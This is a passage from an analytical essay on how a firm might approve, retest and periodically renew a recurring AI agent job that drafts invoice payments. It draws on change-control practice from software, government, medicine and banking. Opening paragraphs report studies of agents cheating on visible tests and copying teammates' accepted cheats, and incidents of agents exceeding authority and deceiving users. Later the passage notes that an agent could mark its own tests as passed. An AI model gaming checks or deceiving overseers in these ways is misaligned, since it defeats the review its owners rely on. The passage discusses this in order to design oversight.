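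Gray Swan's scenarios are not invoice jobs, so the rates do not carry over directly, but they can serve as examples. An agent that cheated in 0.8 percent of runs would have an 87 percent chance of cheating at least once in 250 runs. Even if every cheat were detected, a year with none could not rule out that rate, because it is below the 1.2 percent bound. If an agent cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, an accurate count would reveal the problem within weeks, but the count may rest on checks the agent has learned to pass.

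Cheating can also spread from one run to the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated immediately. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

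These agents shared a record of one another's work, whereas the invoice agent would read notes from its own past runs. Vaid did not test that arrangement, but the effect could plausibly be similar. If a shortcut once led to a released payment and the agent kept it in memory, later runs might repeat the shortcut. Each undetected repeat would then count as another successful run, making the job look safer as the record grew.

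An agent could still earn autonomy, but the evidence must come from a source it doesn't control. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some grounds for optimism. It describes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived somebody, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. For the invoice job, suppliers' monthly statements and the bank's records would provide a similar check.

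The colleague could also check 25 randomly chosen invoices each month, including some that the agent had left for staff, working through each from the original document without looking at the agent's summary. By the end of the year, she would have checked 300. If the agent had handled all of them correctly, she could be 95 percent confident that it had mishandled fewer than 1 percent of the year's 4,500 invoices. Because the sample is random, this holds even if many invoices resemble one another, and the agent cannot know in advance which ones she will check. The result would give the owner a sound basis for judging the past year, but a new model in January would still have to pass its own tests.

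## Which changes are large enough to reopen an approval

A new model is easy to recognize as a reason to test the job again. Over a year, the invoice job will also encounter new suppliers, security patches, edited settings and staff who change roles, and the owner can't treat every one of them like a new model. A material change is one that could alter what the job does or the reasons for having approved it. (Shajari uses "material" more narrowly, for changes that alter what an agent may do.)

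This definition leaves open how likely the alteration must be and who decides. Programmers, IT departments and regulators have had to answer both questions for their own approvals.

### Any difference from the approved version

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Reviewers see a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after the change. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting under which GitHub records the diff at the moment of approval. If a later commit (a saved batch of edits) alters the diff, GitHub dismisses the approval, and nobody can merge the code into the protected version until someone approves it again.

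The strictness has a security purpose. The open-source security foundation OpenSSF warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that without this setting, a developer can get one version approved and then push another. An attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge.

An approval can also lapse because something outside the approved work changes. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) extended the setting to the merge base, the most recent version shared by the proposal and the main code. If the merge base changes after the review, the approval becomes stale, though GitHub preserves it in most situations where the change introduces nothing new. The same update stopped pull requests that pointed to the same commit from pooling their approvals. A finance department could adopt this last rule, so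 that approval of the invoice job would not cover a second job that pays expense claims, even if both used the same agent.

The obvious drawback is false alarms. On Bitbucket, a competing service, rewording the note attached to a commit could reset approvals. Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings* announced an option to keep approvals when the diff is unchanged. For pull requests that need many reviews, GitHub offers a milder rule that keeps old approvals but requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest changes to approve them. It still recommends dismissing stale approvals where people worry about "hijacked" pull requests, in which someone adds unapproved content after the review.

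This rule resembles the exact fingerprint discussed earlier, but re-approving a small change takes little time because a diff shows the reviewer which lines to read. A fingerprint shows only that something has changed. The owner could also use diffs for her page of instructions, the list of tools and the job's settings, which are all short texts. But there is no readable diff between two models, so she would have to run them and compare what they do.

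GitHub can require automated tests as well as human approval, but copying its rules for tests carries two risks. GitHub counts a required test as passed if it was skipped. It also lets any person or program with write permission set a test's result, unless the team specifies which app must report it. If the invoice agent had that permission, it could mark its own test as passed. An owner who relies on tests should count a test that never ran as a failure and keep the results where the agent can't edit them.

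### Changes likely to affect security

A US federal agency may operate a computer system only after a senior manager, the authorizing official, has accepted the risk on the agency's behalf. The current guidance on that decision is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards institute, also known as SP 800-37 Revision 2. After the first decision, a system can move to ongoing authorization. Monitoring then keeps the official informed, and certain events require an immediate review, in addition to any reviews on fixed dates. Each agency defines its own events. NIST's suggestions go well beyond edits to the system:

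- new information about threats
- a rise in the number of problems that monitoring finds
- new business requirements
- a change in the supply chain that affects security
- a new authorizing official
- a significant change to the system or its surroundings

After a review, the official may decide that the risk is still acceptable. NIST reserves formal reauthorization for events that raise the risk above what the agency tolerates, such as a breach or a serious failure of the monitoring. Even then, assessors examine only the controls the change affected and reuse earlier results for the rest.

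A rule for AI jobs could easily leave out two of these triggers: a change of owner and the loss of monitoring. If the owner of the invoice job leaves the company, the job stays the same, but the person who accepted its risks is no longer responsible for it. Under NIST's approach, her successor would read the record and either sign a new decision or set new terms without extending the original end date. If the colleague stopped checking drafts, or the tool logs stopped recording, the approval would need immediate review, because most of the other triggers work only if someone notices them.

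NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system." A 2009 NIST draft set a much lower threshold, covering any change that "has the potential to affect the security state" of a system. Its examples included upgraded applications, new hardware and a move to another building.

Two reviewers objected in comments preserved on OWASP's *Talk:Industry:Project Review/NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009). Dan Philpott pointed out that almost any activity on a computer has the potential to affect its security. He proposed "likely to affect" instead and asked NIST to make clear that its examples count only when they meet the definition. The current text does both, though his comments may not be the reason.

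Walter Houser warned that the definition of a significant change, with its examples, could discourage improvements, because agencies might delay valuable upgrades to avoid reauthorization. But he didn't think leaving the term undefined had worked either. NIST had previously let agencies decide what was significant, and Houser said many had concluded that no change needed to count, largely to avoid reauthorization. He wanted reauthorization only after a fundamental transformation of a system's architecture, mission or technology.

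Houser offered experience rather than data, but the incentive he described is plausible. People who dread a process will either avoid the changes that start it or deny that their changes qualify. Better wording does little to reduce that dread. For AI jobs, delaying an upgrade can also be dangerous, since the upgrade may remove a serious fault, as the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra did.

Houser's remedy has a drawback for the invoice job. A purchase-order lookup that starts returning wrong orders could spoil every draft without transforming anything fundamental. Requiring only an afternoon of testing after most material changes would address the incentive more directly, because the owner would have less reason to argue that a change isn't material. The person who wants the change also shouldn't be the only one to classify it.

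The definition of material change covers any change that "could" alter the job. Requiring a new approval for every such change would repeat the mistake of the 2009 draft. The definition is more useful as a first filter for choosing which changes to review. The likely effect of a change then determines whether anyone needs to test the job or stop it.

### Kinds of change accepted in advance

IT departments avoid many repeated approvals by using "standard changes". ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, defines these in its 2019 edition as low-risk changes that are well understood, fully documented and authorized in advance. Replacing a laptop with another of the same model might qualify. The department assesses the risk once, when it writes the procedure, and staff can then follow it without asking again.

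Under ITIL, an IT department must repeat the risk assessment for a standard change when it modifies how staff carry out that change. If a standard change causes an outage, many departments also withdraw its pre-approval and send later changes of that kind through ordinary review until they understand what went wrong.

A recurring AI job is much like a standard change, in which somebody assesses a procedure once and it then repeats without further permission. But a technician who follows a documented procedure takes the same steps each time, while an agent's instructions leave a great deal to the model, which works out the steps on every run. A new model therefore changes how the job is done even if the instructions stay the same, and under ITIL's rule it would call for a new assessment. The practice of withdrawing standard-change status after a failure is easier to apply to AI jobs, provided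 somebody can recognize the failure.

Medical regulators face a closer version of the problem, because manufacturers want to keep improving AI models inside devices that the regulator has already reviewed. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, recommends three parts:

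1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original submission. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, a maker of software that reads scans might plan to retrain it on newer images and release the result only if it misses no more tumors than before. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would require a new submission.

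The plan resembles a transition envelope that also specifies the tests. For the invoice job, it could fit on half a page. The owner would list one planned change, a newer model from the same vendor. The method would be to replay 20 past evenings, and the new model would pass if it made no wrong payments and left no more than two extra invoices for staff. The impact assessment would cover the faults she has reason to expect, such as duplicate drafts, and how the company would catch them. She would then have made the difficult decision about what is acceptable before anyone was in a hurry to switch.

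The FDA can rely on a device manufacturer's control over a new model, because the manufacturer develops it and chooses when to release it. The owner may get her new model on a date the vendor sets, perhaps without the old one to fall back on. She would also be approving her own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the manufacturer's. A second person in the finance department could at least check whether the passing score is too easy to reach.

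The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in advance. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess whether a system complies with the law, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, explains that a change is substantial only if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. CERRE considers a hiring system whose vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated.

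Providers can therefore choose how many future changes to cover in their first assessment, and covering more saves them trouble later. The owner of the invoice job would also be tempted to approve changes broadly in advance. Approving "any future model" would prevent interruptions, but she would no longer decide whether each new model was acceptable. The purpose test is more useful to her because a move from preparing payments to releasing them would require fresh approval even if the software were identical.

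The law itself would probably not apply to her job, since the uses it lists as high-risk are in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The obligations for those uses now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick of the amendments now in force. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for official guidelines on what counts as a substantial change.

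### Notice in place of permission

FedRAMP, the US government program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has recently moved away from requiring providers to request permission before making a significant change. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes that requirement as one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP now wants agencies to get new capabilities without undue delay.

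The replacement sorts changes by kind. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of a set of rules launched in June, has the provider ask a series of questions in order. The first is whether the change is significant at all. If it is, the provider checks whether it would move the service to a different class of certification, which requires a new assessment. If not, the change falls into one of three groups:

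| Kind of change | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, updated firewall rules, refreshed access tokens | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customers' data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses customers' data in a new way, such as training on it | Notify customers 30 business days before starting, again with final plans 10 business days before, and again after finishing and after checking the result |

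Adaptive is the default category, so a provider can make a change that is neither routine nor transformative and tell customers afterward. The provider classifies each change itself, but it must keep records of how it evaluated the change. In every notice, it must explain the category, analyze the impact, and give the name and title of the person who approved the change. FedRAMP can also require a provider to get advance approval again if the provider is under a formal plan to correct its failings. In an emergency, a provider may act first and complete the notices and assessment later.

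These rules already apply to services seeking the newer of FedRAMP's two types of certification. In January 2027 they extend to the older type and to existing certificates, with some grace periods. It is too early to know whether requiring notice protects agencies as well as requiring permission did.

For the invoice job, notice suits changes that the owner might want to question but would rarely refuse. But a deadline of ten business days is too long. The agent would run ten times before the notice had to arrive, and at the trial's rate of 14 drafts a night, it would prepare 140 payments. The owner should hear about an adaptive change before the next run. She also needs a way to act on the notice, such as a pause button, and enough time to use it before any money leaves.

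FedRAMP's categories are also wrong for her purposes because they concern security and the handling of customers' data. A new model could be secure, count as an adaptive change, and still prepare the same payment to the printer twice.

### What surveys found about outside approval

FedRAMP's new rules are based on the idea that asking for permission often delays improvements without making them much safer. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now at Google that surveys people who build and run software.

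*Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim based on four years of these surveys, compares four arrangements: approval of every change by an outside body, such as a manager or a committee (a "change advisory board"); outside approval of high-risk changes only; review by fellow programmers; and no approval process. Teams that needed outside approval for every change released software less often, took longer to get a finished change into use, and took longer to recover from failures, while their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better overall. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

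DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report also examined this question, surveying almost 1,000 people recruited through mailing lists, social media and referrals. The researchers grouped teams by respondents' reports of how often they released software, how long changes took, how quickly they recovered from failures and how many changes failed. Teams with a heavy approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group, and the researchers again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. Only about one respondent in eight was in the lowest group, so most teams with heavy approval were not in it.

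These are correlations, and several explanations fit them. Approval may slow teams down, or a company may impose approval because its software keeps failing. Banks with forty-year-old systems may have slow releases and many committees for largely unrelated reasons.

DORA's performance measures also make its findings harder to interpret. Two of the four measure speed, and waiting for a committee takes time, so some of the link between committee approval and poor performance is true almost by definition. The failure rate is a better test of whether approval makes changes safer, but equal rates don't prove that approval is useless. If companies use committees mainly for their most fragile systems, equal rates could mean that the committees are preventing failures. The rate also counts a misaligned button the same as a day-long outage, and a committee might prevent only the outage. Finally, the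 same person reported both the process and the results, so frustration with one may have led to harsher answers about the other.

A company could test these explanations by sending a random half of its medium-risk changes to a committee, letting the other half go ahead after peer review, and comparing the number and cost of the failures. Without such an experiment, the surveys give good reason to doubt that an extra signature makes a change safer, but not enough reason to abolish approval for the riskiest changes.

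The owner of the invoice job also differs from the committees in these surveys because she wrote the instructions and knows the suppliers. The committees typically review work from many teams and may know little about any of it. Her review is closer to peer review, at least for changes she can understand. If the change were inside the vendor's model, she would have no more inside knowledge than a committee.

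### Scoring the risk of each change

If approval is worthwhile only for risky changes, someone has to identify those changes beforehand. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models that Meta trained on past code changes to estimate how likely a new change is to cause a serious fault for users. Meta could then hold back changes whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, and lower the threshold at sensitive times.

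Holding back a random 10 percent of changes would catch about 10 percent of the faults. A simple statistical model caught more, and language models trained for the task caught more still. The last column below shows the simple model's results adjusted by the improvement that Abreu and colleagues report.

| Share of changes held back | Faults caught by the simple model | Faults caught by the best language models |
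|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Scoring helps because a reviewer with limited time would find far more faults among high-scoring changes than in a random sample. But more than half of the faults came from the 90 percent of changes with the lowest scores. Serious faults are also rare. If one change in 1,000 caused one, holding back the 10,000 highest-scoring changes out of 100,000 would catch 42 of the 100 faulty ones and delay 9,958 harmless ones. The number of faults prevented might be lower than 42, because a reviewer might still approve some of the faulty changes.

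Meta can do this because it has a long history of changes and knows which ones caused faults. The invoice job might go through a dozen notable changes in a year and perhaps one known failure, which is far too little data to train a model. A vendor that runs thousands of similar jobs could pool their histories, if its customers agreed. Until then, a finance department has to sort changes by judgment, and Meta's results suggest that this may not work very well. Sorting is also harder for the invoice job because its changes range from a patch to a reorganization of the finance department, while programmers' changes are all of one type.

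Nor can a risk score, any more than a test of the agent, decide whether the company should pay suppliers without review.

### Six changes to the invoice job

The owner could combine these rules into four responses. If she approved the job to handle that kind of change, it continues. If she or her colleague might need to do something differently, the job continues and they are told about the change. If the change could affect how well the agent does its approved work, the agent is retested before the next run. If the change would let the agent do something new or would remove a safeguard, the job stops until she approves it.

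| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier that went through the usual purchasing process sends its first invoice | Continue | Handling new invoices is the job, and the purchase order provides a check on each one |
| The mail service installs a routine security patch | Continue | Delaying it would leave a known weakness open, and a nightly count of invoices would reveal missing mail |
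| A different employee in the finance department takes over releasing payments | Notify | A person still reviews each draft, but the new one needs to know what to look for |
| The vendor replaces the model with a newer one from the same family | Retest | The owner's evidence concerns the old model |
| A colleague rewrites the purchase-order lookup | Retest | Wrong orders could make wrong payments look correct |
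| The accounting connector gains a tool that can edit suppliers' bank details | Stop until approved | The agent could redirect money without exceeding the $2,000 ceiling |

The two changes need different retests. To retest the model, the owner can replay past evenings. That replay uses saved purchase orders, so it would bypass the rewritten lookup. To retest the lookup, she needs to run the new code on current orders and compare the results with what staff see in the purchasing system. If either test fails, the change moves to the last category.

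If the owner can block the new bank-details tool, the rest of the job is still as she approved it, so it can continue that night and suppliers can be paid. This follows NIST's practice of reexamining only what a change has affected. If she can't block the tool, for instance because the connector's functions can only be turned on or off together, the whole job has to wait.

Some of these responses are debatable. The agent may misread the layout of the new supplier's invoices, so a cautious owner might ask to see the first draft for each new supplier. The new employee may be much less careful than the old one, which would weaken the job's main safeguard without removing it. If two categories seem to fit, the stricter one is safer. A change that nobody can classify should wait until a person has reviewed it, which is also the default under a transition envelope.

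### A harmful change that passes

CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them on the ward afterward. The monitoring system sets its alarms partly by the earlier rating, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The maker of the rating system then recalibrates it on data from more recent patients. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients, and a plan approved in advance covers it. But the same rating now indicates a slightly different level of risk, so the monitoring system may receive inputs outside the range its maker tested. It may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Judged separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

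Something similar could happen to the invoice job. Suppose the purchasing department is tired of invoices that nobody created an order for. An employee there changes a setting so that the purchasing system reads the shared mailbox each afternoon and creates an order for any invoice below $2,000 that lacks one. The change makes sense for the department, which wants complete records of its spending.

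That week, a regular supplier bills the company $1,640 for paper that nobody ordered. Previously, the agent would have found no matching order and left the invoice for staff. Now it finds an order with the right supplier, goods and amount, because the purchasing system copied all three from the invoice a few hours earlier. The agent prepares the payment, as its instructions require. The next morning, the colleague sees a familiar supplier and a perfect match. To reject the draft, she would have to know that nobody had asked for the paper.

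The job would continue under the owner's sorting. The model, instructions, tools and ceiling are the same. The lookup correctly returns the orders in the system, and new orders arrive every day. A replay of past evenings would also succeed, because the saved orders date from before the new setting. The employee in purchasing had no reason to notify anyone, since the change wasn't to the invoice job.

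The only visible difference would be a seeming improvement, as the number of invoices the agent left for staff fell from four of 18 in the trial to almost zero. The owner might catch the problem if she treated a sudden drop in that number as seriously as a rise. She could also have the accounting system reject any draft whose purchase order is newer than its invoice. But she would have to think of that condition first, and the trial gave her little reason to, because every order she checked that evening was older than its invoice.

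## Approvals that expire on a date

A change-based trigger wouldn't alert the owner when the purchasing system starts creating orders from invoices, because nobody involved thinks of that as a change to her job. An expiry date doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change. If her approval ends on 31 March, she has to look at the job in March even if everything seems the same, and she may then ask why the agent has almost stopped leaving invoices for staff.

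An expiry date also catches jobs that nobody needs any more. Suppose the owner set up a second job that emails her a list of overdue invoices every Friday, and the company then bought software that shows the same list. If she never switches the old job off, it keeps its access to the mailbox and the supplier records. The job hasn't changed, so a rule that requires fresh approval only after a change will leave it running.

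Expiry dates can also help a company find jobs whose owner has left. NIST treats a change of responsible official as a reason for review, but that works only if somebody knows which jobs the departing employee owned. When an approval expires, the renewal request goes to the former owner, and the company learns from the lack of a reply that the job has no owner.

### Dates, run counts and disuse

An expiry date suits risks that grow over time. For example, suppliers replace their billing software and employees change roles at the same pace whether a job runs every night or once a month. An approval can also expire after a set number of runs or a period of disuse.

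A run limit suits risks that come with each run. At one run per weeknight, a limit of 50 runs lasts ten weeks. If somebody changes the schedule to hourly, the job reaches the limit in about two days, whereas an approval that expires after ten weeks would allow 1,680 runs. A run limit also suits a job that starts whenever an email arrives, since a surge of mail would trigger the review sooner.

People's logins often expire when they go unused. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to remove or disable user accounts within 90 days of inactivity. This rule needs adjusting for a recurring job, because each run counts as activity on the job's account. The overdue list would count as active every Friday even if the owner had not opened it for a year. A better measure is whether a person has used the results. The overdue list would then expire, while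 the invoice job would continue for as long as the colleague was releasing payments.

### How often to review the job

Frequent reviews take up staff time, and infrequent ones leave stale approvals in force for longer. Suppose each review costs c dollars, the approval goes stale λ times a year without anyone noticing, and an undetected stale approval costs k dollars a year. If T is the time between reviews in years, the owner carries out 1/T reviews a year. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, T/2. The yearly cost is therefore about

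c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λk/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λk)

For the invoice job, assume that a review costs $100 of the owner's time and that two changes a year go unnoticed. Assume also that each of these changes costs $50 a week, or $2,600 a year, in duplicate payments and late fees. Then T is √(200/5,200) = 0.196 years, or about ten weeks. On average, a stale approval would last about five weeks before the owner found it in a review.

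| Time between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of stale approvals | Total | Total if a second change adds no further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $1,300 | $200 | $1,500 | $1,490 |
| 10 weeks | $520 | $500 | $1,020 | $962 |
| 13 weeks | $400 | $650 | $1,050 | $954 |
| 26 weeks | $200 | $1,300 | $1,500 | $1,156 |
| 52 weeks | $100 | $2,600 | $2,700 | $1,576 |

Engineers have long used this calculation for equipment whose failures stay hidden until inspection. Rodrigues Dias (2006), in *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems*, credits Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with first analyzing the problem in 1963, and Nakagawa and Yasui with the square-root rule in 1979. The rule is an approximation that counts the harm from every change separately, although a second failed condition may add little harm when the approval is already stale.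 In the model Rodrigues Dias uses, a failed system can't fail again until an inspection finds and repairs the fault. The refined formula for that model gives about 12 weeks for the invoice job.

The exact interval matters little. By the simple formula, reviewing every 13 weeks instead of every ten adds $30 a year, and an interval twice or half the best one adds only 25 percent to the cost. Because the formula takes a square root, the owner would have to misjudge c, λ or k by a factor of four to be that far off. Rodrigues Dias found that the exact interval also mattered little across a range of failure patterns. In one case, an interval 13.6 percent too long raised the total cost by only 0.6 percent. A quarterly review would therefore be reasonable for the invoice job, even though all three inputs are guesses.

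The formula does make some assumptions that could mislead her:

- Changes come at random, at a steady average rate. A model retirement that the vendor has announced should get its own review near that date. As *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* points out, finding the exact best interval would require knowing how failures are distributed over time, which the owner doesn't.
- Only changes that escape every other check count toward λ. If she adds change-based triggers that catch three changes out of four, λ falls from 2 to 0.5 and the best interval doubles to about 20 weeks.
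- Each review finds everything that is wrong. If a careless review finds a given problem only half the time, the average delay triples, from half an interval to one and a half.
- The losses from a stale approval build up steadily.

### Losses on the first bad run

The last assumption fails when a single run can do serious damage. Suppose that each time the approval goes stale, the first bad run also causes an immediate loss of L dollars. The yearly cost becomes

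c/T + λkT/2 + λL

The new term doesn't contain T, so changing the interval can't reduce it. Even if L were $50,000, the formula would still give a review interval of ten weeks.

For example, the accounting connector might gain its tool for editing suppliers' bank details on a Tuesday afternoon. At nine that evening, the agent could then read a fraudulent email and change a supplier's account number. A review in June, or even on Wednesday morning, would come too late to prevent the change. To guarantee a review before the first bad run, the owner would have to review the job before every run. At $100 a review and about 250 runs a year, that would cost roughly $25,000 a year, and she would no longer be giving a standing approval.

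Only controls that work on the same night, or before the money leaves, can protect her here. They include the effect ceiling, a block on new tools, and the colleague who releases the payments. Expiry limits how often a mistake repeats. If reviews happen every ten weeks and the review finds the problem, a stale approval covers about 25 runs on average and at most 50.

### Intervals that organizations have chosen

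US federal agencies used to reauthorize their computer systems every three years, so a problem that only the review could find would go undetected for 18 months on average. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, June 2014) explained how agencies could move to the continuous monitoring that NIST's current framework describes. The three-year rule was by then 14 years old, and Ross said in GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* that agencies had been "a little bit hesitant" to leave the static process behind.

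The formula may partly explain the move. If software can check a system for a hundredth of the cost of a full reauthorization, the best interval between checks is a tenth as long. But an automated check may find fewer problems than a full assessment, and neither document reports whether agencies caught more problems after the change.

PCI DSS requires a company to review user accounts at least every six months, and management must confirm that each person's access is still appropriate. For application and system accounts, which would normally include an AI agent's, the company sets the frequency through its own risk analysis. The standard wouldn't apply to the invoice job unless the job handled card data. On the owner's figures, a six-month interval would cost about $1,500 a year, compared with $1,020 for a ten-week interval.

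Claude Code's /loop command repeats an instruction while a session stays open, and its tasks expire much sooner. In March 2026, when the command was new, The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* said they lasted three days. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* now says seven. After seven days, a task runs one final time and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run," but doesn't explain why the limit is seven days.

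A user who wants a task to run longer can cancel and recreate it before it expires. Anthropic also suggests its cloud and desktop tasks for longer-lasting schedules, and mentions no expiry for either. The strictest limit therefore falls on the least risky kind of job, because a forgotten loop already stops when the user closes the session, while a forgotten cloud task can keep running with the computer off.

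### Renewing access to a bank account

Open banking is a large-scale example of forced renewal. It lets customers give another company's software access to their bank accounts. A bookkeeping service, for example, can collect a small business's transactions several times a day with nobody present. EU law requires customers to prove their identity with "strong" authentication, such as a password and a code on a phone, whenever they access an account online. From September 2019, banks could waive this for balances and recent transactions, as long as the customer authenticated at the first access and at least every 90 days afterward. If the customer didn't renew, the service lost its connection to the bank.

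Many customers missed the deadline. According to FDATA's *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, companies typically lost 20 to 40 percent of their customers at the 90-day mark, with individual losses ranging from 13 to 65 percent. FDATA is a trade body for these companies and collected the figures from them, so it had reason to present the rule in a bad light.

In its most detailed example, 32.7 percent of one company's customers didn't renew and stopped using the service. More than half of them later logged in again, which suggests that they still wanted it. Of the customers who stayed, only 40 percent (about 27 percent of all customers) renewed on time and avoided an interruption, and the rest reconnected later. Fewer than one in six of all customers stopped and didn't log in again, so the expiry ended possibly unwanted access only for them.

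Renewal also made work for bookkeepers and accountants. FDATA describes a 2020 survey of nearly 500 of them in which 97.3 percent said they spent time chasing clients to renew, and 76.6 percent said they often had to work with out-of-date records. Some clients wanted to make their accountant a user of the bank account so that the accountant could renew for them, which would have expanded the access that the rule was meant to limit.

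*90 days impact*, by OBIE, the body that ran the UK's open-banking standards, estimates that 55 percent of consents under the first version of those standards, or about 2.3 million of 4.2 million, were repeats after 90 days. That version had no separate renewal step, so customers had to repeat the whole consent process.

The UK responded by making renewal easier, which reduced c in the formula and left T unchanged. OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains that customers no longer had to return to their bank every 90 days and could reconfirm their consent with the service itself. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* (2022) describes the new step as a choice between "yes" and "no".

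The EU lengthened T instead. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules, proposed extending the period to 180 days and received 1,278 responses. Some respondents feared that a longer period would leave more time for fraud, while others wanted a year or no renewal at all. The EBA kept 180 days in its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), explaining that abolishing renewal would have required changing the underlying law. The EU combined the longer period with an event-based trigger, so banks can still demand authentication sooner if they have documented reasons to suspect unauthorized access.

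The EBA also found that banks applied the 90-day rule differently. Some asked customers to renew access every 90 days, others more often or at every access, and customers with accounts at several banks often had to renew access to each account on a different date. An owner with ten recurring jobs would have the same problem unless she gave them all the same review date.

Outside the banks, the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the UK regulator on consumers' interests, also defended renewal. It accepted that renewing every account every 90 days might be too cumbersome, but it wanted to extend the period to six months or a year rather than abolish renewal, because expiry protects people who have stopped using a service or are less comfortable with technology. It also proposed a reminder every 90 days telling customers who was reading their data, on what terms, and how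 to stop it.

Nobody in this debate produced a count of the fraud or unwanted access that renewal had prevented, so its benefit, unlike its drawbacks, has been argued but not measured. The next EU rules rely more on customers checking for themselves. They require dashboards where customers can see, withdraw or restore access, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Clifford Chance expects the rules to apply from around the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026).

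### Antibiotics that stop unless a doctor renews them

In hospitals, an automatic stop order ends a drug treatment after a set number of days unless a clinician renews it. Many hospitals use these orders for antibiotics because unnecessarily long treatment helps resistant bacteria spread.

*Impact of Removal of Automatic 7-Day Stop Orders for Inpatient Antimicrobials* (2020) reports on three teaching hospitals that ended such a policy. Patients received a median of 644.5 days of antibiotics per 1,000 days in the hospital while the policy was in force and 686.2 afterward, so use was about 6 percent lower with the stop orders. The researchers also examined 150 patients' records from each period and found that nine patients had accidentally missed a total of 17 days of treatment under the stop orders, even though staff had a dashboard for spotting missed doses. None of the 150 patients from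 the later period had missed treatment this way. The benefit is less certain than the harm, because a separate analysis found no statistically significant jump in antibiotic use when the policy ended.

A shorter interval is not necessarily stricter in practice. Engels, Evans and McKenna (2004), in *Effect on Duration of Antimicrobial Therapy*, studied a hospital that removed its seven-day stop order and later introduced a five-day one. They compared about 5,000 courses of treatment in each period:

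| Policy | Courses longer than eight days |
|---|---|
| Stop after seven days | 11.8% |
| No automatic stop | 17.2% |
| Stop after five days | 15.6% |

Engels and colleagues suggest that five days was too early for doctors to feel confident about changing a treatment, so some may have ordered longer courses at the outset to avoid the reminder. A shortage of pharmacists may also have contributed. The same could happen with a recurring job. If the owner must renew the invoice job after five runs, she has seen only one week of invoices and has little to base a decision on. A date just after the first month-end would give her more to judge, because she would have seen the unusual invoices that come then.

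Missed renewals can do serious harm. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier report from another hospital, where six treatments failed in one year because nobody had reordered the drugs. The missed doses may have contributed to four longer hospital stays and one death. In five of the six cases, staff had not attached the expiry notice to the doctor's orders.

Other results are mixed. *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* (Oliver, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) found that median treatment fell from 6.2 days to 5 at one hospital, with no safety concerns, but the policy excluded many serious infections and the study covered only 362 patients. *Safety of Automatic End Dates for Antimicrobial Orders to Facilitate Stewardship* (Ross, Beus and colleagues) found no difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions at a large children's hospital. Public Health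 Ontario's *Automatic Stop Orders* summarizes a study in which removing an automatic stop policy made no significant difference to how long doctors treated pneumonia caught in the hospital.

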